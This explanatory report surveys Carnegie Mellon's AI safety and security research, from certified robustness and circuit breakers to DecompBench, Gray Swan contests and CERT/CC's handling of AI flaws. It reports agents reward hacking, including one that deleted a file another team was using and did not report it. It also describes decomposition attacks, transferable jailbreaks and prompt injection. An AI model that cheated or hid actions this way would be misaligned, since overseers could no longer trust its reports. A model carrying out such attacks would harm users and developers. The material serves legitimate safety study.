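# Carnegie Mellon University's research on AI safety, security and policy

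## Who works on AI safety at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon University, a private research university in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, is one of the places where artificial intelligence began. In the mid-1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built the university's early AI research, helped write the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and which many historians consider the first AI program. In June 2016 the university and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a public workshop on the safety and control of AI, the third of four the White House arranged that year.

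William Scherlis, the computer scientist who organised the workshop, thought the field was young enough for engineers to make safety part of ordinary practice. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) listed some of the problems: how a car in a construction zone on a rainy night should hand control back to its driver, whether a system stays safe as it keeps learning, and what happens when separately built learning systems meet. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and now head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at a technical session the day before, according to the programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions*. The White House report that followed recommended research on longer-term AI capabilities and how to manage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI,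 welcomed this recommendation in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

### The bodies and their funders

Carnegie Mellon has no single department of AI safety. The work goes on in several bodies with different paymasters and different audiences.

| Body | What it is | Who pays | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science (the Griffin School), including the Machine Learning Department | Academic departments | Tuition, research grants and gifts | Students and the research field |
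| CyLab | University-wide institute for security and privacy | Research grants and partner companies | Researchers, students and partner companies |
| Software Engineering Institute (SEI) | Research centre that the university runs for the government | US government, mainly for defence | Federal agencies, and makers and users of software |
| Block Center for Technology and Society, including the Responsible AI initiative | Centre linking research and public policy | Founding gift from Keith Block and Suzanne Kelley | Policymakers, unions, the press |
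| K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies | Ethics programme | The law firm K&L Gates | Scholars and professionals |
| AI Measurement Science and Engineering centre (AIMSEC) | Joint research centre with NIST, the US standards agency | NIST and the university | NIST, and people who test AI systems |

The SEI is the least conventionally academic of these groups. Its work follows the needs of its government sponsor. It houses the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, and a newer team that deals with flaws in AI systems.

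The Block Center opened in 2019 with money from Keith Block, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and his wife, Suzanne Kelley, according to the Block Center's *About Us*. The Griffin School backs the center's Responsible AI initiative, which draws on the whole university. The initiative funds research projects and runs an "AI 101" programme for labour unions, journalists and government staff, according to the Block Center's *Responsible AI*. The K&L Gates initiative mostly brings people together. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* describes a one-day conference planned for November 2026 on where medical AI has delivered value and where it has fallen short.

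These bodies share people, so counting centres overstates the number of separate research groups. AIMSEC's list of 20 papers from 2025 and 2026 includes work by Lujo Bauer, a CyLab researcher; Hoda Heidari, who has held a professorship endowed by K&L Gates; and Zico Kolter of the Machine Learning Department, who also chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

The largest gift is not specifically for safety. On 30 September 2026, Carnegie Mellon University announced $3 billion from Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026). Computer science will receive $500 million of it, according to *$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026). A new campus in Miami will receive $2 billion, and other projects in Pittsburgh will receive the remaining $500 million, according to *Hedge fund CEO Ken Griffin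 gives record $3B to Carnegie Mellon* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Griffin also joins the board of trustees. The computer science school, which now carries his name, has many interests besides safety, so the gift is weak evidence of how much the university spends on safety.

Grants more closely related to AI safety are far smaller. In October 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, chose three Griffin School faculty for a programme that will share up to $16 million over three years among 28 researchers, an average of at most about $570,000 each. *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) describes their plans. Andrea Bajcsy will work on steering general-purpose robots away from unsafe behaviour, partly by getting them to predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help. Daniel Fried will look for ways for teams of AI agents to verify one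 another's commitments, and Akari Asai will study agents that assist scientific discovery. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports CoRe Safe AI, a centre for conceptual research on safety, according to the centre's website.

### Attacks, jailbreaks and robustness

Much of the university's technical work starts from adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input so that an AI system gives a wrong or forbidden output. In a 2019 study, for example, Mahmood Sharif, Bauer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, together with Michael Reiter, now at Duke University, designed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else. The frames looked much like ones sold online, and a person looking at the wearer would have noticed only the glasses. Reiter said in Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *AI is on a Runaway Cybersecurity Train*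 that fooling the software was "not that hard".

A jailbreak is an attack that uses a prompt to get a language model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The model may fully understand the request and still fail to refuse it.

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly when someone tampers with its input. Ordinary accuracy is a bad guide to it, because accuracy is an average over the inputs that happen to turn up, while an attacker looks for the inputs that fail. A classifier that is right on 99 of 100 everyday photographs may be wrong on nearly every photograph an attacker has altered. An image classifier f is robust at an input x, up to size ε, if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε. A mathematical guarantee of this is called certified robustness. Robustness is harder to define exactly for text, because one changed word can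 turn a harmless request into a dangerous one and there is no obvious measure of a "small" change. Researchers therefore tend to judge a language model's robustness by how often attacks on it succeed.

### A limit on fair prediction

An AI system can also do harm when nobody attacks it. American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and in 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined one of them, Northpointe's COMPAS. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants labeled high-risk did reoffend.

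Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, written at the university's Heinz College, proved that no adjustment of the score could have satisfied both sides. The proof needs four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend
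- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high-risk
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk

Take a group of N people. The reoffenders number pN, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. The others number (1 − p)N, and the score wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Rearranging gives

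FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, then by the formula their false positive rates must differ, unless the score never wrongly flags anyone.

Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If a score had a positive predictive value of 65% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, its false positive rate would be about 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. If a high-risk label also added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average about seven weeks more than white defendants, even though the label is equally likely to be correct for both groups.

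One objection to ProPublica was that it had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, at a score of 4 out of 10. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at 7. Two other teams reached results closely related to her theorem at about the same time. The theorem does not settle which kind of equality a court should want, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The theorem also does not show that the base rates are accurate. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, part of the gap in p reflects policing.

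### A safety standard for driverless vehicles

Philip Koopman, an engineer, worked on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon for more than 25 years. He tried to work out how a company can show that a vehicle with no human driver is safe when the technology keeps changing. His answer went into UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published on 1 April 2020.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A company that claims its car detects pedestrians reliably at night, for example, would have to explain why it believes so, provide the test data, and address what could undermine the claim, such as a dirty sensor or training data with few pedestrians in dark clothing. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics that a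 safety case must address, including risk analysis, data integrity and the validation of machine learning. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

This makes the standard flexible but limits what compliance proves. UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and it does not cover road testing or the ethics of releasing a product. Two companies could both follow it and still put cars with quite different levels of safety on the road.

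UL 4600 is only partly Carnegie Mellon's work. Philip Koopman "originated" it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Philip Koopman*, and he told Congress that he was its primary author (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). But Underwriters Laboratories developed it with Koopman's company, Edge Case Research. A panel of carmakers, insurers, regulators and others reviewed and voted on the text. Koopman is now faculty emeritus, according to GBH's *Philip Koopman*.

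The driverless-vehicle companies Waymo and Aurora both refer to the standard in their published safety documents, according to ULSE, the standards organisation that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. ULSE also notes that no federal rules specific to autonomous vehicles require them to do so. For automated trucks, ULSE reports that a proposed law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers to have a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as a conventional one.

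### Long-term risk

Koopman studies machines already on the road, while the centre for Conceptual Research on Safe AI focuses on future systems. According to CoRe Safe AI, its founders see early safety work as either practical, such as keeping the first self-driving cars from crashing, or very abstract, because the systems that worried people did not exist. Capable language models have since made experiments possible. The centre welcomes these experiments but holds that studying only today's systems draws attention away from problems still to come. It wants theory that takes the experiments into account but also goes beyond them.

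Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at the university, directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which studies game theory for AI agents. Unlike human players, two AI agents may be copies of the same program, or may be able to read each other's code before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so standard theory predicts that both will betray. But if both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. This is an old example in game theory, and even a trivial difference between the two programs destroys the cooperation. Part of the aim of research on cooperative AI is to find more robust arrangements.

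Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at the university, questions a more basic assumption about what an AI catastrophe would look like. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller, familiar disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, manipulation and job losses build up over time. They weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

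Researchers usually treat these harms as ethical issues, separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, this separation is a mistake, and work on disinformation or the security of ordinary software also reduces existential risk.

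The argument depends largely on whether the harms compound. Societies have survived wars, depressions and epidemics, often by repairing one kind of damage before the next arrived, and a weakened democracy is far from an unrecoverable civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that markets, institutions and public trust depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest. This mechanism is plausible but has not yet been quantified, and she leaves it to other work to locate the critical thresholds.

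Carnegie Mellon researchers see the dangers of AI differently. In September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had called for a global slowdown for fear that AI could destroy humanity, CBS News' Pittsburgh station interviewed a Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in AI security (*Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"*). The professor accepted that AI could go rogue but considered the dire warnings misplaced. Kasirzadeh takes the prospect of catastrophe seriously and thinks the usual picture of a rogue system leaves out another way it could happen. Koopman's complaint about machine learning is more immediate: it has "no common sense; it has false confidence".

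## Making models resist deliberate attack

In 2016, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter showed that printed eyeglass frames could fool face-recognition software. Good defences took longer to develop, as researchers would train an image classifier to withstand the known attacks and then someone would break it with a stronger one. Testing could not establish that a classifier was secure, because a test shows only that one particular attack failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offered certified robustness, a guarantee that holds no matter who designs the attack.

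### A guarantee for images

Randomized smoothing works with any image classifier f, including a very large neural network. It has five steps:

1. Add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel of the image. The standard deviation of the noise is σ.
2. Run f on the noisy copy, and repeat many times with fresh noise.
3. Take the most common answer as the final one.
4. From the counts, work out a lower bound p on the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy.
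5. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the bell curve lies. R is a distance, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64 and no change smaller than that can flip the answer.

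The proof rests on overlap. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if the shift is small, the new cloud mostly covers the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and even there the original answer keeps a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

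In the example, a change of size 0.5 brings this down from 0.9 to about 0.61, which is still a majority. A change of size 0.64 brings it down to one half, and the guarantee ends there. Two other teams had already proved guarantees for the same method, but with smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from p alone.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. It has to be estimated from samples, so the certificate carries a small risk of error, which the user chooses. Sampling also limits the radius. If f gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 copies, all with the same answer, would raise R only to about 1.9. More noise also increases the radius, but it obscures the picture and f starts to make mistakes.

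The results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show this trade-off. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that holds out to the given radius.

| Radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

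In 2019 no other kind of certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. But the radii are small. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. A pair of patterned eyeglass frames alters far more of the picture than that, so the guarantee would not have covered Sharif and colleagues' attack.

### From pixels to words

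A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small change, so it makes sense to require a model to give the same answer for every image within the radius. In text, changing a single word can alter the meaning more than rewording the whole passage.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) set out a general form of randomized smoothing that does not need Gaussian noise or continuous data, so a guarantee could count changed words instead of measuring pixel distance. But the number of changed words is also a poor guide to meaning, and someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, at any length, without staying close to a starting text.

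In 2023 Kolter, Andy Zou, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues found that automatically generated text could defeat the safety training of language models, and that text developed on open models also worked on closed ones.

Kolter has since begun studying why attacks transfer from one model to another. If models share weaknesses because they learn from much the same text, a developer gains little by keeping its model secret. If the cause is that companies do their safety training in similar ways, they could vary it. Schmidt Sciences is funding the work as one of 27 projects in a $10 million programme, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offers the projects computing support, and OpenAI offers access to its models.

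### Circuit breakers

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still produce harmful text if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the model's ability to produce such text directly, so that a model that starts a harmful answer cannot finish it.

The method acts on the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which a language model turns text as it processes it. Training uses a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, along with two sets of examples. One set contains harmful material and the other ordinary conversations, with some refusals added for models that already refuse well. Each set has its own loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

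- **Rerouting loss**, on the harmful examples: max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))
- **Retain loss**, on the ordinary examples: ‖r_old − r_new‖

Here r_old is the original model's representation of an example and r_new is the new model's. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss turns the representation of harmful material away from its old direction until the two are at right angles, where the loss is zero. The later stages of the model then lack the information needed to continue the harmful answer, so the output breaks off or turns to nonsense. The retain loss penalizes changes to the representations of all other material. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

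Zou and colleagues tested two small open models under nine kinds of attack and once with no attack. The table shows the average share of harmful requests each model complied with, and its score out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

| Model and training | Harmful compliance | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 |
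| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers and related methods ("Cygnet") | 0.8% | 8.21 |

Adversarial training means training a model on examples of attacks. It did slightly better than circuit breakers against the attack used in its training (7.8% compliance, compared with 11.2%) but much worse against most others, and it made the model considerably less capable. Circuit breakers barely reduced the model's capability on these tests and remained effective against attacks not used in training.

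Circuit breakers soon failed against one kind of attack, which alters the numbers that represent the input words. Zou and colleagues had included such an attack among the nine they tested, though they called it an unrealistically strong threat, and reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% with a modified attack of the same kind. These attacks require a copy of the model, so someone typing into a company's chatbot cannot use them, but anyone can download an open model. As with earlier defenses for image classifiers, the low success rates applied only to the attacks the defenders had tried, and circuit breakers come with no certified radius.

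Zou and Fredrikson did this work at Gray Swan, an AI security company with a commercial interest in the defence succeeding. That makes Schwinn's outside test more valuable. Kolter is the company's co-founder and chief technical advisor, according to Datadog's *Zico Kolter*.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Language models now also work as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as databases, file stores and messaging systems. This gives attackers another way to exploit them. In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful job into steps that each look innocent. Attackers used this method on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

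*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a test for this weakness. Its 253 tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. They are based on 101 hand-written plans, each a diagram of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Each agent received every task twice, once whole and once in pieces, with the conversation history wiped between pieces to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. Most of the scoring was automatic and checked what had changed in the agent's working environment.

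Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they saw them whole. When they received the tasks in pieces, the same six refused at least one step in only 5.5% to 17% of them. They fully completed between 43% and 68% of the tasks this way, up from at most 2.8%. The seventh, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks even when it saw them whole, and its success rate doubled from 16% to 32%. When an attack in pieces failed, it was usually because the agent made mistakes in the work. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the attacks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, respectively, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

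The team also gave the whole tasks to a weak model without safety training, to test whether attackers need a capable model at all. The weak model refused none of the tasks but failed to complete any, so an attacker does gain something by tricking a stronger model.

The agents are only partly to blame. Three safety filters, shown the steps one at a time, labelled about 97% of them harmless, and an agent that refused such requests would be useless for office work. With the history wiped, the agent also cannot detect what the steps add up to. A defender would have to monitor a user's requests over time, and even that fails if the attacker spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models. Kothamasu and colleagues leave defences to later research. The university's own account, *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers* (Williams, 2026), goes too far in saying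 that DecompBench "prevents malicious actors" from misusing chatbots, since the benchmark only measures the problem.

The measurement is also limited because audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half the tasks, every task is in English, and the larger models were tested only once.

### Warnings for the user

Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav, two of the researchers behind DecompBench, also worked on SafetyNudges, a free Chrome extension. It addresses a danger that can arise even without an attacker, when a chatbot flatters its user, invents a fact or presents itself as having feelings, and the user does not notice. According to Williams, Yadav had the idea after learning that some chatbots were talking with children.

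The extension sends each exchange to a language model from a different company, so an Anthropic model normally checks ChatGPT and an OpenAI model checks Claude. The checker looks for 14 kinds of problem. A small label under the chatbot's answer shows whether it found any, and clicking it brings up the explanation, with the relevant passages highlighted. The extension never blocks or changes an answer.

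In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested the extension on 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. It checked conversations silently in the first week and showed its warnings in the second. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour did not clearly change. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how much the chatbot flattered.

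The evidence for greater awareness is fairly weak. The study had no comparison group without warnings, and participants could earn up to $40 for giving feedback on the warnings, so they had a reason to pay attention. In ordinary use, people might soon stop looking at the warnings, because the checker flagged 44% of answers in the second week and more than nine in ten of those flags were for minor concerns.

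It also isn't obvious which flags are right, because human judges often disagree. On 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, the checker agreed with them 75% of the time about whether there was any problem. A second person, labelling independently, agreed with them 71% of the time, so the checker is about as reliable as a human judge on this question.

### Gray Swan's public tests

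Gray Swan also pays the public to break models. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a month-long contest held with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. In another contest, in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even a 0.3% rate doesn't make a model very safe against a patient attacker, who would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts if each had an independent 0.3% chance.

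Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, some of which measure resistance to jailbreaks. In its November figures, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time.

The result that drew the most attention concerns agents that cheat when nobody is attacking them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job, or oversteps a limit it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a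 large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

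The order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat barely more often than GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be due to chance. Models with low scores may also have cheated without being caught. For this reason, UK AISI, which uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, treats its counts as lower bounds.

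Models that cheat less are not necessarily harder to attack. Google's newest models cheat more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Kolter told TechCrunch that anyone deploying a model wants to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default".

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. However, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, whose model ranked first.

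## How the Software Engineering Institute handles flaws in AI systems

Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards has to decide whom to tell and when to go public. Publishing immediately helps attackers, but a developer told privately may do nothing. People who find flaws in ordinary software face the same choice, and the SEI's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has helped them with it since 1988. It uses coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which every affected developer gets a private report and time to fix the flaw before it is made public.

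### From private report to published note

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and its other guidance describe the usual course of a case:

1. A researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.
3. If they accept, they try to contact the maker, which can review the report in an online workspace called VINCE.
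4. They plan a publication date, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact.
5. If the maker replies, they help it develop and test a patch, and help warn companies that build on its product. If it doesn't reply, they try to alert those companies themselves.
6. They publish a vulnerability note, which credits the researcher unless he or she prefers otherwise.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* applies the deadline whether or not a patch exists. This puts pressure on slow makers and lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature. CERT/CC may publish before the deadline if attackers are already using the flaw, or after it if the repair requires a change to a technical standard.

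### When there is no patch

Flaws in AI are harder to detect and repair than flaws in ordinary software, according to RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, partly because a trained model's behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers fitted to data. A software maker can usually find the faulty lines of code and replace them, but a trained model has no such lines. A company can train the model further or put a filter in front of it, but new versions of an attack may still get through.

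*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for software flaws. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), by SEI researchers and university colleagues, calls many AI flaws "unpatchable" and points out that image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks after more than a decade of research.

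Ordinary computing has unpatchable flaws too. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Companies respond by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder and adding other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, with some changes to disclosure. Coordinators would treat an unpatchable weakness as a general class and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. They might also need more time and have to involve more parties, especially for open models, because a developer cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded.

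### The AI incident response team

In the summer of 2023, SEI researchers decided that AI needed its own response team after seeing a steady rise in attacks on AI systems and attacks that used AI. The Artificial Intelligence Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) began operating partially that August and was fully running by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The university announced the team in November.

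AISIRT has four components: an incident response group, a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that tracks current threats. It concentrates on systems that defence and national security organisations use, as one would expect from the SEI's funding. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, its scope also includes commercial platforms and critical infrastructure, and anyone who discovers an AI flaw can report it through CERT/CC's existing form.

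Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, and her SEI colleague Gregory Touhill described their first lessons at a security conference in 2024. The main lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They had found flaws throughout AI systems, in both the model and the surrounding software, and thought that established security processes could be extended to cover them. But the complexity of these systems made flaws harder to diagnose, and the tools for finding them were not ready. They also wanted AI developers to learn secure programming and to let testers attack a system throughout its development. These were two leaders' impressions of their own team after little more than six months, and McIlvenny expected at least 20% of its structure to change.

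CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists 15 consecutive notes from 7 August to 16 September 2026, of which three are about AI software. The others cover products such as a backup program, a video game and a pair of wireless earbuds. This gives only a rough idea of how much of CERT/CC's work now concerns AI. The database omits reports that CERT/CC declined or is still working on, so it doesn't show how many AI flaws the SEI has handled.

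### Two jailbreaks on many chatbots

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, describes two flaws in AI models, each reported by a different person. Each jailbreak worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One affected eight products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The other affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own but was more concerned that so many products shared the weakness. This fits the earlier finding by Zou, Kolter and colleagues that attacks transfer between models.

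CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, then responsible for Grok, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days' notice, slightly more than the usual 45, while X had only 17. CERT/CC gives no notification date for Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

DeepSeek is the only company with a statement in the note. It had concluded that its model hallucinated the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" it appeared to reveal, and so had leaked nothing. It called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in the architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's security. CERT/CC's entry for DeepSeek reads "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak. However, DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked, and CERT/CC names DeepSeek's product among those affected.

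DeepSeek may be right about the architecture, since similar training could also explain why eight separately built products fail the same way. Either way, users are exposed to the same attack.

It is also unclear what the companies did about the jailbreak. CERT/CC writes that affected makers provided statements and changed their services to prevent it, but lists the other six companies as having sent no statement. It does not name the companies that made changes, so users can't tell which chatbots became safer.

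Flaws in the software around a model are easier to deal with. One of the 2026 notes concerns a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running models. It saved code from a remote source to disk before checking for consent. In principle, a programmer can fix this by making the check come first. Another note concerns Sentry Seer, an AI tool for finding bugs, which could run an attacker's input in a privileged environment. Its maker can restrict what the tool can run.

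The security company Expel has tracked 50 CVE entries associated with Anthropic's Claude and says all of the exposure is in the tools around the model. Updating to version 1.0.111 fixed one flaw in Claude Code that let attackers run commands. Users can check whether they have that version, but CERT/CC could not give a version number that fixed the jailbreaks. Even a fully updated agent still depends on a model that someone may be able to trick.

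### One report for many companies

Without CERT/CC, the people who found the 2025 jailbreaks would have had to contact eight companies separately. Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), a free, open-source system, is meant to let people file a single report instead. Shayne Longpre of MIT led the project with researchers from Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face. McIlvenny and Greg Strom, an SEI software engineer, advised them and co-authored the paper.

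In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems. They found that many AI researchers did not know these systems existed, and that the systems collected very different information. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

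FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which later questions appear. For example, a flaw that has already hurt someone counts as an incident, and a reporter sees questions about attackers only if malicious use is plausible. A yes to the third question ends the normal process, and the reporter is referred to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

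The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the file, based on the products named in the report, and the reporter makes the final choice. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which avoids creating a central store of reports on unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal.

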